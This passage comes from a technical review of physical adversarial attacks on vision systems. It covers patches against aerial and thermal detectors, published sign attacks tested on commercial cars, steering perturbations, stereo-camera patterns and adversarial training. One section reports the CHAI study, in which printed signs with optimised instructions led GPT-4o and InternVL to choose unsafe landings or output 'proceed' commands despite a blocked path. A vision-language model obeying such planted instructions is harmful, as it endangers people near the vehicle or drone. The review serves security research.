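| Side street, roof | 29.0% | 71.2% | 74.9% | 71.5% |
| Side street, ground strips | 22.0% | 81.4% | 57.1% | 25.2% |
| Car park, roof | 51.3% | 87.8% | 49.1% | 25.4% |

In the side street, the roof patch lost none of its effect when moved from the computer to the real car, while the strips lost much of theirs. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on their exact position relative to the car, whereas the roof patch moves with it. This is plausible, but the direct comparison used only two stationary cars in one street.

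The reversal also depends on how one measures success. Besides the objectness score, Woo and Lee calculated mean average precision, a standard measure of how completely and accurately a detector finds objects, which an attacker wants to lower. In the digital test, it was 56.2% without patches, 7.5% with their ground strips and 6.0% with their roof patch, so the roof patch was already slightly stronger by this measure.

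Their conclusion about weather also depends on the measure. They simulated rain, fog, snow and changes of light when computing some patches, and concluded that this did not help. The simulation weakened the patches' effect on objectness in all six comparisons, but strengthened their effect on mean average precision in all six.

The car park results were much less consistent than those from the side street. The roof patch had its strongest digital result there, but outdoors it reduced the white car's score by only 25.4%, compared with 79.2% for a blue car parked in the shade. Woo and Lee's abstract gives only the side-street range for the roof patch, which leaves out the two weakest results.

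The car park figures are hard to interpret because Du and colleagues filmed the cars with and without the adversarial patches, but not with a printed random pattern. In the digital test there, a random pattern of the same size reduced the score by 51.3%, no doubt partly because it hid most of the roof. The printed adversarial patches reduced the score by less than that on the grey and white cars, so covering the roof could account for some or all of the effect on those two cars.

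Du's group tested fewer conditions than the amount of footage implies. The two sites produced 7,351 frames, but at 25 frames per second this is just under five minutes of video, and the side-street footage without patches lasts only 21 seconds. Consecutive frames show the same car in nearly the same light and position, so they add little independent evidence. The group said that the cost of flight approval and staff, and conditions they could not control, kept them from testing every combination of light and movement.

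A single frame can overstate the effect even more. In the picture that Du and colleagues use to illustrate the ground strips, the score falls from 0.914 to 0.288, about 32% of its original value. On average over all frames, 43% of the score remained for the grey car and 75% for the white one. If the white car had also started at 0.914, its typical score with the strips in place would be about 0.68. That is above the detection threshold of 0.5 that the researchers used in their digital tests, so the detector would still have found the car despite the drop in confidence.

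### Brightness and coloured light

Changes in lighting can disable a patch in ways that digital tests miss. In a 2024 experiment at Graz University of Technology, reported in *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh made the same changes physically and digitally to one indoor scene with a few household objects and a patch meant to stop YOLO from detecting them. The fixed scene was far less varied than a street, but it let the researchers change one factor at a time.

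With the patch in place, mean average precision was 0.40 when a coloured lamp lit the scene. It was 0.14 when the lamp's effect was imitated digitally, with settings chosen to match the real picture as closely as possible. The digital test therefore made the attack look much stronger than it was.

Brightness produced an even clearer difference. The digital patch worked at every brightness tested, but when the picture was overexposed, YOLO performed as well with the printed patch as without one. In an overexposed area, a camera records different bright colours as the same maximum value, which erases the contrast within the pattern. The researchers had fixed the exposure time to produce this condition, so a camera that adjusts its exposure automatically might avoid it in the same room. Strong sunlight or headlights could still overexpose part of a picture.

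Changing the patch's angle gave similar results in both settings. The patch still worked when tilted up to about 40 degrees away from the camera, but lost its effect when rotated by more than 20 degrees within the picture. This agreement between settings seems to conflict with Yuan and Zhang's finding that overlays can be badly wrong at steep angles. However, the two groups used different patches, models and scenes, and Schack and colleagues moved the patch within a fixed scene instead of moving the camera around an object. The accuracy of an overlay may therefore depend on the arrangement.

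### Studies that report success in both settings

Several papers from 2026 report strong results on the computer and in reality. The most thorough concerns thermal cameras, which record heat instead of visible light. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) fixed 36 squares of insulating material, each 6 centimetres wide, inside a coat. The squares looked black to the camera. The group optimised their positions and angles on a three-dimensional model of a clothed person so that the detector YOLOv9 would miss the wearer from any side.

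Eight volunteers took part in the physical tests. For the main measurements, the researchers recorded 100 videos, half of them outdoors, of volunteers turning on the spot 3, 5 or 7 metres from the camera. They took 6,000 images from the videos, 2,000 each for the optimised coat, a coat with randomly placed squares and an ordinary coat. The table shows how often the detector missed the wearer.

| Clothing | Digital test | Indoors | Outdoors |
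|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coat | 4.7% | 7.1% | 8.4% |
| Randomly placed squares | 38.2% | 26.5% | 23.0% |
| Optimised squares | 86.4% | 80.1% | 76.9% |

The optimised coat lost only 6 percentage points indoors and 10 outdoors. The random squares, which served as the control, lost more, so the advantage of the optimised arrangement grew from 48 points in the digital test to 54 in both physical ones. This suggests that dark squares became less effective in any arrangement, but the benefit of arranging them well remained. That fits the theory, because large squares form a coarse pattern that a camera can easily resolve.

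Zhu and colleagues also looked for angles where the attack was weak. They analysed 100 images from each of 11 directions at a distance of 5 metres, and the success rate exceeded 77% in every direction. This rules out a blind spot masked by averaging, at least at that distance.

Temperature is a more serious limitation. The researchers note that above about 30 degrees Celsius, the insulating squares become nearly as warm as the wearer's body, so the pattern hardly appears in the image. The average outdoor success rate therefore depends on how many hot days it includes. It also depends on the detection threshold, which was set at 0.7, so a person YOLOv9 detected with a confidence of 0.65 counted as missed. In the digital test, the success rate rose with the threshold, but the optimised pattern performed much better than both controls at every threshold tested.

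Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, tested a narrower set of conditions. Their method, TriPatch, attacks the detector's confidence, the position of its boxes and the step that removes duplicate boxes. In digital tests on one collection of pedestrian photographs, they took each detector's output on the clean pictures as 100%. Patches computed and tested on the same detector reduced mean average precision to between 0.9% and 28.4%, depending on the detector.

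In the measured physical test, volunteers wore a 24-centimetre square patch 0.5, 1 or 1.5 metres from the camera, either facing it directly or turned 30 degrees to either side. The researchers ran 20 trials at each of the nine combinations of distance and angle and reported high success rates in a chart without exact figures. Even if all 20 trials at one position succeeded, the true success rate there could plausibly be as low as 86%.

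The short test distances are the greater weakness. Yan and colleagues describe 1.5 metres as a typical far-range condition for surveillance, but many security cameras observe people from much further away. At 10 metres, the patch would appear less than a sixth as wide as at 1.5 metres. The physical test compared people wearing the patch with people wearing none, so it does not show how much of the effect a plain square of the same size would have produced by covering part of the body.

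*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has good controls in its digital test. The researchers computed a patch called AdvAD on two detectors and tested it on those two and a third. On a large collection of everyday photographs, mean average precision averaged 28.3% with AdvAD, 50.5% with a white patch, 54.2% with a grey one and 56.3% with random noise. Covering the objects therefore cannot explain most of AdvAD's advantage.

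The physical evidence for AdvAD consists of example pictures of vehicles, people and other objects, indoors and outdoors. The paper claims consistently high success rates in reality but doesn't give the number of trials or successes. A picture can show that a patch worked once, but readers cannot tell how many other frames the researchers rejected. If a patch worked in only one frame in 20, a ten-second video at 25 frames per second would still contain about a dozen frames in which it worked.

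The high success rates in these papers are therefore compatible with the failures that Yuan and Zhang found. The thermal tests covered all viewing directions and a moderate range of distances, with proper controls, and they support a claim of consistent success in cool or mild conditions. TriPatch's measurements stop at 1.5 metres, and AdvAD's pictures are not enough to estimate a success rate.

### Attributing the losses to the imaging chain

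In the work on aerial images, the main thermal tests, the Graz experiment and Yuan and Zhang's photographs, the researchers tested each pattern on the model they had computed it for. A change of model therefore cannot explain the losses, which makes these results more informative about the imaging chain than the others.

The same knowledge also makes the success rates a weaker guide to practical danger. An attack computed on a substitute model would lose further effectiveness, as Jan's group found when it switched networks. In digital tests, AdvAD's patch did fairly well against the one detector not used to compute it. The detector's mean average precision was 32.1% with that patch and 56.9% with a grey one. But this is little evidence of how well the patch would work when a camera and an unfamiliar model both weaken it.

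Even with the same model, the difference between a digital and a physical score does not measure the camera's effect alone. The aerial researchers calculated their digital scores from one set of pictures and filmed different cars for the physical test. Misplaced strips, a different car colour and the loss of printed detail could all lower the physical score. The Graz experiment and Yuan and Zhang's matched views are better suited to separating these causes because they keep the scene the same.

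None of these studies tested minimal perturbations. All the patterns were large enough to be visible, at least to the camera used, and many still failed under some conditions. Overexposure and hot weather can remove nearly all of a pattern's contrast, and strengthening the pattern then helps very little. When the imaging chain only weakens a pattern, using a larger patch does help, as Yuan and Zhang found, and the Graz group found the same.

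A more decisive test would photograph the optimised patch, a random patch and the bare object from the same positions, then run the same model on the photographs and on digital versions of the same views. It would report results separately for each distance, angle and lighting condition, including those where the attack failed. The thermal study had the right controls and Yuan and Zhang had the matched views, but neither study had both.

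## Tests on complete vehicles and commercial products

Most of the outdoor tests used models that the attackers knew completely. A carmaker keeps its model secret, and the car's software combines the model's outputs over many frames before it brakes or displays a sign.

### Published attacks on four car models

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether published attacks could hide road signs from cars on sale. They borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024, each with a traffic sign recognition system that reads signs through a camera and displays them to the driver. To protect the manufacturers, they disclose only that the four are among these five: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

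Wang's group chose three attacks that had also fooled models other than the ones used to compute them. The first was the sticker method from Eykholt's group, in its version for detectors. Zhao and colleagues published the second in 2019, and Jia and colleagues published the third in 2022. None of these groups had released its code, so Wang's group rebuilt the attacks after consulting the original researchers. On research models, the rebuilt versions succeeded in 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of cases, compared with published rates of 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%. Errors in the rebuilt attacks are therefore unlikely to explain the results on the cars.

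Wang's group computed each attack on two research detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. Car 1 recognised only stop signs, cars 3 and 4 only speed limits, and car 2 both, giving five functions to attack and 30 combinations in all. For each combination, the researchers drove past the sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a parking garage, in afternoon sun. They counted an attack as successful if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it.

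The table counts successful runs, adding together the versions computed on the two detectors.

| Attack | Published success on unfamiliar models | Car 1, stop sign | Car 2, stop sign | Cars 2, 3 and 4, speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt's group | 18.9% | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Zhao's group | 46.1% | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Jia's group | 89.8% | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 18 |

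The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations, giving an overall success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The two successful attacks hid the stop sign from car 2 in all three runs. One was the attack by Eykholt's group, which had the lowest published rate of the three. The attack with the highest published rate failed every time, although Jia's group had once used it successfully on an unnamed commercial car. Success on unfamiliar research models poorly predicted which attack would work on a particular car.

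Three runs are weak evidence about any single combination. An attack that works 60% of the time would fail three times in a row in about 6% of such tests. But the three runs agreed in all 30 combinations. If many of the attacks had worked 20% of the time, for instance, about half of those would have given mixed results. Most of the attacks therefore probably worked either almost always or almost never under these conditions.

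Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This seems too generous, because it counts the sales of all five brands, including the one they did not test, and assumes that one model represents everything its brand sells.

### Sign memory

The cars displayed a new speed limit only as they passed the sign, and car 2 kept displaying a stop sign until the car had passed it, so the displays did not show what the cameras detected from moment to moment. Wang and colleagues tested how long the systems stored a sign. They parked each car, showed it an ordinary sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign, and drove past the empty spot 20, 40 or 60 seconds later.

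In every run, Cars 2, 3 and 4 still responded as if the sign were there, even after 60 seconds. Ordinary tracking software usually drops an object after at most three seconds without a detection. The researchers call this behaviour spatial memorization, in which the system stores a sign's type and position until the car passes that position. Car 1 did not retain the sign in any run, but the shortest interval tested was 20 seconds, so it might retain signs for less time than that.

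With such a memory, a single correct detection defeats an attack that hides a sign, while a single false detection is enough for an attack that makes a non-existent sign appear. Suppose a car has 20 independent opportunities to detect a sign as it approaches. An attack that hides the sign 90% of the time must succeed at all 20, which has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. An attack that produces a false sign 10% of the time needs to succeed only once, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

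Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into two measures. They divide the distance d over which a model normally detects the sign into n segments. In segment i, hᵢ is the share of frames in which a hiding attack succeeds, and aᵢ is the share in which an appearing attack does. If the car travels at speed v and needs time t to memorise a sign, it has d/(nvt) opportunities in each segment. The success rates for a whole approach are then

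SysHA = ∏ᵢ hᵢ^(d/(nvt)) for hiding, and

SysAA = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − aᵢ)^(d/(nvt)) for making a false sign appear.

They applied the first formula to printed stop signs that they had tested outdoors on research models at distances of up to 30 metres. The table shows how the attacks performed on the models used to compute them.

| Hiding attack | Average share of frames | Whole approach, with memory |
|---|---|---|
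| Eykholt's group | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Zhao's group | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Jia's group | 47.5% | 5.2% |

Memory can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. Zhao's group's appearing attack succeeded in only about a third as many frames as their hiding attack. But over a whole approach, the formulas predict success rates of 87.6% for the appearing attack and 45.1% for the hiding attack. Wang and colleagues did not test this prediction on the four cars, where they tried no appearing attacks.

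These percentages depend heavily on t, which the researchers could not measure exactly. Their experiment showed only that one second is long enough to memorise a sign, so they averaged the results over values from 0.05 seconds to one second and over speeds from 25 to 35 mph. For Zhao's hiding attack at 35 mph, the formula gives 74% if memorising takes one second and 0.2% if it takes 0.05 seconds. The formula also treats the opportunities as independent. If success depended mainly on the light that day, the opportunities within an approach would tend to succeed or fail together, and memory would make less difference.

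The low speed in the parking garage probably made hiding a sign harder than it would be on a street. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than four seconds at 30 mph. If the memorising time is one second and the attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each opportunity, it would succeed in about 9% of approaches at 5 mph and 68% at 30 mph.

### Camera, model and memory

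To hide a sign from one of these cars, a pattern had to survive the imaging chain, fool a model the attackers had never examined and, on at least three cars, overcome the memory. The 6.67% therefore does not measure how much of a perturbation a camera destroys. It is even less informative about minimal perturbations, because all three attacks use visible patches designed to work from many distances. The researchers could rule out one other explanation, that the cars took the signs from a digital map, because no map would include temporary signs on a garage roof.

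Memory does not explain which attacks succeeded. All six attacks failed on car 1, which had no lasting memory, while two attacks hid stop signs from car 2 every time, even though it memorised signs it detected. Those two patches must have worked almost continuously during a slow approach, so car 2's camera must have preserved enough of the pattern for them to work. Differences between the models may well explain why the same patches failed on car 1, but its camera or tracking software could also be responsible.

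Measurements on research models separate the causes somewhat better. The models used to compute the printed stop signs failed to detect them in 64% of frames on average, and six other research models failed in 39%. When Wang and colleagues applied the memory formula to those six models, the rate fell to 12.6%. On the cars, attacks on stop signs worked in 2 of 12 combinations, or 17%. The similarity between 12.6% and 17% could easily be a coincidence, since the formula assumes faster driving and one of the two cars that read stop signs had no lasting memory.

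### Missed detections without missed stops

A year earlier, some of the same researchers had tested whether the same attacks would make a self-driving car run a stop sign. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed full-sized signs and filmed them from the road with a phone, at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They ran research detectors on the videos and used the resulting detection rates in a driving simulator. The simulated car's object-tracking, planning and control software came partly from real driving systems.

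None of the attacks made the car cross the stop line in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, even though the most successful one had a misdetection rate of 71.2%. The table compares each attack's rate with the rate for an unaltered sign, calculated by averaging the paper's detection rates over the same nine distance ranges.

| Detector | Attack | Unaltered sign missed | Altered sign missed |
|---|---|---|---|
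| YOLO v2 | Eykholt's group | 66.4% | 71.2% |
| YOLO v3 | Zhao's group | 44.5% | 53.1% |
| YOLO v3 | Jia's group | 44.5% | 53.3% |
| YOLO v5 | Jia's group | 26.0% | 41.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | Zhao's group | 0% | 5.2% |

Most of the 71.2% thus comes from distances over 20 metres, where YOLO v2 never detected even an unaltered sign. The calculation counts those misses as successful attacks, although the attack did not cause them. The 56.8% in the later study has the same flaw, because it uses the same measurements up to 30 metres. The memory formula avoids the problem because a segment with 100% success does not change the product.

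The attacks also had too little effect at the distances where the car had to decide to brake. The car needed about 15 metres to stop at 30 mph. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLO v3 still detected the sign altered with Zhao's method in 90.4% of frames, so the tracking software registered the sign in time.

The original attacks had spread their effect over many distances, including some where a missed sign makes no difference. Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to concentrate on the distances that affect braking. The average misdetection rate in that range rose from 31% to 69%, and the car crossed the stop line in about 70% of runs. These results support the qualified form of the argument's fourth step.

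The 70% figure omits three combinations of detector and speed. According to the paper, it covers only cases in which the car always stopped for an unaltered sign, but the main results report no failures to stop for unaltered signs at any speed. The paper does not resolve this inconsistency.

The finding that the car never missed a stop also depended on how the car was set up. With gentler braking, the original attack by Jia's group made the car drive past the stop sign in 20% of runs with one tracker and 50% with another. In a separate test, the researchers digitally added a published T-shirt pattern to videos of pedestrians. Even before any redesign, the pattern led to simulated collisions in 47% of runs.

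The simulator may also have made the task easier for the car, because it removed each detection at random, independently of earlier frames. Real misses often come in clusters, and a tracker that tolerates scattered misses may lose an object after many in a row.

### Small self-driving platforms

When the control software is simpler, a model's errors can affect the steering almost directly. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) attacked small research vehicles that follow a track at one to two metres per second. For each camera frame, a network predicts a point to steer towards, and a controller converts that point into a steering command. The vehicles have no object tracker or sign memory to correct an isolated error.

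Each run consisted of five seconds of normal driving, then eight seconds of attack. The researchers made ten runs per attack and measured how far the steering value moved from its normal-driving average.

| Condition | Mean steering deviation |
|---|---|
| Normal driving | 0.018 |
| Delayed frames | 0.067 |
| Random noise added to the image | 0.196 |
| One-step gradient attack | 0.272 |
| Iterative gradient attack | 0.419 |
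| False lane lines projected onto the track | 0.274 |
| Steering target replaced by the attacker | 0.723 |

The gradient attacks changed steering considerably, but the perturbations never passed through a camera. Nguyen and colleagues assumed that an attacker had already broken into the vehicle's software, and they added the perturbations to the image just before it reached the network. The results therefore show how an intact perturbation can affect a moving vehicle, but they don't show whether a printed one would work.

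These perturbations were also far from minimal. The stated budget was one unit on the network's normalised input scale, or about 57 grey levels, which is seven times the common CIFAR-10 budget. A smaller budget of 0.3 appears in a sample from the experiment's log, so the exact strength is uncertain.

The iterative result is hard to interpret for two further reasons. The attack started at a random point within the budget and took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move each value by at most 0.1 from that point. With a budget of one unit, most of the perturbation would have been random noise. The attack's calculations also reduced the vehicle's frame rate by 68.5%. This was probably not the main cause of the deviation, because deliberately delaying frames reduced the frame rate even more but barely affected the steering.

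The projected lane lines were the only attack that passed through the camera, and they changed the steering about as much as the one-step attack did. They imitated the features that the network uses to steer and had not been calculated against it, so their effect did not depend on the camera preserving a faint pattern. The experiment did not record whether the vehicles left their lanes or hit anything, and a deviation in the steering value is only indirect evidence of danger.

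### Written instructions

Some research robots and drones choose their next action using vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. Because these models can read, an attacker can put up a sign with a misleading instruction. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) optimised the wording and appearance of such signs and tested them on two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL2.5 8B. Both models date from 2024, so the results may not apply to current ones.

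The researchers first added the signs digitally to images for three tasks. One drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing, another had to identify a particular police car, and a self-driving car had to decide what to do in traffic. The next table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted on images not used to design the signs.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
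|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

InternVL often gave the attacker's answer even when no sign was present, so the attack's success rates on this model overstate the sign's effect. In the driving task, for example, the sign raised the rate by only about 18 percentage points.

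Burbano's group also ran the landing task in a flight simulator, where the view changed continuously as the drone descended. Without a sign, the drone always chose the safer of two roofs. When the other roof had a sign labeling it safe, the drone landed there in 92% of runs.

For the physical test, the researchers printed signs and photographed them with the front camera of a small robotic vehicle. A second vehicle blocked the way, so the correct command was to stop. The researchers varied the lighting and the positions of the vehicle and the sign, and counted how often the model output a command to proceed.

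| Position of the printed sign | GPT-4o | InternVL |
|---|---|---|
| No sign | 4.3% | 17.4% |
| On the vehicle ahead | 87.8% | 54.3% |
| Beside the route | 92.5% | 42.1% |

GPT-4o thus gave the wrong command at least as often with printed signs as in the digital driving task, although the two tests used different scenes. One answer contained both a warning that driving forward could cause a collision and a decision to proceed, with the sign given as the reason. The percentages measure how often the model gave wrong commands, not how often collisions occurred.

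When Burbano and colleagues tested without a sign, they also removed the object that held it. They reported no results for a blank sign or one with irrelevant text, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the instruction from that of an extra object in the scene. The digital tests suggest that wording matters a great deal. In the landing task with GPT-4o, signs with optimised colours but poorly chosen words succeeded only 6.3% of the time.

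Large letters can stay legible in a camera image because they are coarse and high-contrast, and because people design writing to be read from different angles and in different light. A model that reads signs in ordinary photographs has also learned to cope with many of these changes, so the attacker does not need to stay close to a decision boundary.

Even so, the signs' appearance affected how often they worked. In the landing task with GPT-4o, plain, readable signs with suitable wording succeeded in only 25.5% of cases, and optimising their colours as well raised this to 72.8%.

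Burbano's group also used the landing task to compare signs optimised for one image with signs optimised for several. When they optimised a separate sign for each image, GPT-4o gave the wrong answer for 84.4% of those images, but only 48.4% of new ones. Signs optimised over several images worked on 72.8% of the original images and 71.4% of new ones. Optimising over several images therefore reduced success on the original images, but the signs worked almost as well on new ones. EOT has a similar effect on patches.

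The researchers optimised the printed signs for GPT-4o and InternVL and tested them on the same models, so the results do not show how well a sign would work on a vehicle with an unknown model.

### Repeated patterns and stereo cameras

Some vehicles and robots estimate distance with two cameras mounted side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different positions in the two images, whereas a distant one hardly shifts. Software matches each point in the left image with the same point in the right image and calculates the distance from the shift:

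distance = focal length × camera spacing / shift.

A repeated pattern can make the match ambiguous. Suppose the cameras are half a metre apart, have a focal length of 1,000 pixels and face a striped surface 10 metres away. The correct shift is 50 pixels. If the stripes repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 40 and 60 pixels fit just as well but would give distances of 12.5 and 8.3 metres.

In September 2026, the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* reported that a team led by Sara Rampazzi had found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then underestimated the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team used simulations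 and a real vehicle at a controlled test site.

The Florida pattern works because both cameras capture its squares clearly enough for the software to match them wrongly, whereas a camera can average away a fine chessboard perturbation. The error comes from the geometry of the method, which may be why it occurred in different algorithms and models. Rampazzi notes that it can also happen without an attacker, for example with the regular bars of a fence.

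Repetition alone does not always cause a large error. In a test reported in *DepthVanish* (2025), a simple repeated pattern inside a small patch produced an estimated distance of 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7 metres. According to the paper, plain repetition creates too little ambiguity within a small patch, so an effective patch needs a more elaborate structure. The Florida team, by contrast, says a small pattern can be enough if an attacker places it well. The announcement gives no success rates, pattern sizes or distances, so it is unclear whether the two results conflict or describe different patterns and depth-estimation systems.

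## Which approximations training makes, and how much margin each uses up

Training a model to withstand adversarial perturbations also relies on approximations. An engineer can measure robustness only against the perturbations that a search program finds, on the available pictures, with one computer's arithmetic and within a chosen budget. After deployment, the model faces better attacks, new pictures, other hardware and changes outside that budget. The margin here is the logit margin, the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, and it benefits the defender.

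### A bound on the error

Let m(x) be the lead that the engineer computes for a picture x under the worst perturbation found in training. Let M(x) be the lead that remains in deployment, under the worst perturbation the model actually meets. Suppose the two differ by at most η on every picture that matters:

|M(x) − m(x)| ≤ η.

Therefore, M(x) ≥ m(x) − η. If m(x) is greater than η, then M(x) is positive and the deployed model gives the right answer.

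Several approximations usually separate m from M. If we correct them one at a time, and the i-th correction changes the lead by at most ηᵢ, the total change is at most η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₖ.

In a hypothetical example, the correct class leads by 2.0 logits under the worst perturbation found in training. A better search would lower that lead by at most 0.9, the product's image-resizing software would shift it by at most 0.3, and the chip's arithmetic would shift it by at most 0.0001. Together these could reduce the lead by at most 1.2001, leaving at least 0.7999. If the trained lead were only 1.0, the bound would not guarantee a correct answer, but the model might still be right. For example, the better search could lower the lead by 0.9 while the resizing raises it by 0.3, leaving about 0.4. A trained lead larger than the sum of the limits is therefore sufficient but not necessary, because the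 errors rarely all reach their limits in the same direction.

The same inequality applies to an attacker who optimises a pattern in a simulator. If the wrong class leads in the simulation by more than the simulator's error, it also leads in front of the real camera.

The lead and η must be on the same scale. Doubling all of a network's logits doubles both its lead and its errors, so this doesn't help the defender.

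Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, uses a bound of this form to certify individual pictures. Suppose the lead changes by at most L logits when the input moves by one unit of L2 length. A perturbation of length ε can then cost at most Lε. The label is safe if

m(x) > Lε + ρ,

where m(x) is now the lead on the unaltered picture and ρ is an allowance for rounding errors anywhere within ε of it. This check does not depend on a search for bad perturbations. Its weakness is that L is a worst-case value for the whole network, so the check can reject pictures that are in fact safe.

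### Searching for the worst perturbation

Adversarial training tries to solve a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ).

Here θ denotes the weights of the network f_θ, and the loss ℓ measures how wrong the network's answer is. For each training picture xᵢ with correct class yᵢ, the inner maximisation looks for the most damaging perturbation within the budget. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss under those perturbations.

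Training solves the inner problem of finding the perturbation with the highest loss only approximately, usually by projected gradient descent. Any perturbation it finds is one the attacker could use, so its loss cannot exceed the true maximum. Training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and a low value can mean either that the model is robust or that the search missed a stronger perturbation.

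#### Defences that blocked the search

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference, whose inventors claimed without proof that they were robust against attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on gradients that were misleading or useless to the attack. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, while staying within the perturbation limits the inventors had chosen.

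One kind of defence cleans each picture with a processing step g before passing it to the classifier f. If g has no useful gradient, an attack that follows the gradient of f(g(x)) fails. But g is designed to leave the picture nearly unchanged, so Athalye and colleagues ran g normally and calculated the gradient as if g changed nothing. This gradient is slightly wrong at each step, but good enough over many steps. Against defences that transform the picture at random, they used EOT, averaging the gradient over many of the defence's transformations instead of a camera's.

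Under these attacks, accuracy fell to between 0 and 9% for six of the seven defences, and to 55% for the seventh. For three of them, the inventors had proposed adding adversarial training, which these figures exclude. The search error had concealed nearly all of these defences' weakness, so a modest allowance for η would not have been enough to protect them.

The two defences that did not depend on misleading gradients both used adversarial training. The version by Madry's group, with an iterative inner search, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255. The other defence precomputed iterative examples on an earlier model, used only one-step attacks while training the final one, and kept 15% accuracy at about half that budget. The methods also differ in other ways, so search quality may explain only part of the gap.

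Athalye's group listed five signs of misleading gradients, such as a one-step attack beating an iterative one, or an attack with an unlimited budget sometimes failing. Researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the five signs do not cover every case, particularly among defences that add random noise inside the network. A defence that shows none of the signs may still have a large search error.

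#### The collapse of one-step training

An iterative search adds a lot of computation to training because every step needs another gradient calculation for every picture. A one-step search needs much less computation, but it can fail suddenly and completely. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with different inner searches and a budget ε of 8/255. They tested each classifier with a much stronger attack of 50 steps and ten random starts.

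| Inner search during training | Accuracy, clean pictures | Accuracy, strong attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of ε from the clean picture | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| One step of ε from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 1.25ε from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 2ε from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| Seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 minutes |

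The size and starting point of the step explain much of this pattern. A step of ε from the clean picture moves every pixel value to the limit of the budget, and so does a step of 2ε from a random start after clipping. The model is then never trained on smaller changes, so it can learn to be right at the limit while remaining wrong halfway there. With a step of ε from a random start, about half of the values stop short of the limit, and with 1.25ε about three eighths do. Wong and colleagues likewise suggest that the failed models had adapted to a restricted set of perturbations.

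The failure, called catastrophic overfitting, happens abruptly. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a CIFAR-10 network that failed this way around its thirteenth pass through the training pictures. Its accuracy under an iterative attack suddenly fell while its accuracy under the one-step attack rose, on test pictures as well as training pictures. The network had adapted to the weak one-step attack rather than memorised particular pictures. According to *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), such a model learns to make its gradient useless for finding adversarial examples.

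This undermines choosing a margin larger than a known error, because the error, η, isn't fixed. Training can reduce the measured loss by making the model more robust or by making the search less accurate, and the formula counts both equally. When collapse happens, the margin against the one-step attack rises while the real margin disappears. Kurakin's iterative attacks had a similar weakness, because their high scores on the digital file were often lost in printing.

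Wong's group could also avoid the collapse by stopping training early. With early stopping, a model whose training perturbations started from the clean picture kept 38.9% accuracy under the strong attack, but only 71.1% on clean pictures. Other researchers have since tried reusing perturbations from earlier passes, or keeping the gradients at clean and perturbed pictures similar. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reviews several such remedies and says they do not adequately explain why the collapse occurs. Avoiding the collapse remains a standard test for new methods, and *SORA* (2026) includes plain one-step training among its comparisons to show how well other methods do so.

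### Too few training pictures

The bound must hold on every picture that matters, including pictures taken after training, but the engineer can measure leads only on the pictures at hand. Even from exact measurements, the engineer can infer little about the leads on other pictures, because two photographs usually differ by much more than any perturbation budget.

In 2018, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues showed in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that robustness can require far more examples than ordinary accuracy does. They analysed two classes whose members scatter around opposite centres, θ and −θ, in d dimensions (θ here is not a set of weights). θ has length √d, so a typical entry has size 1. Each coordinate of an example also has normally distributed noise, whose standard deviation σ can be as large as a small multiple of d^(1/4).

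A single example is enough to learn a classifier with an error of at most 1% on clean inputs. For robustness against changes of up to ε in every value, the number of examples needed grows roughly as

n ∝ ε²√d,

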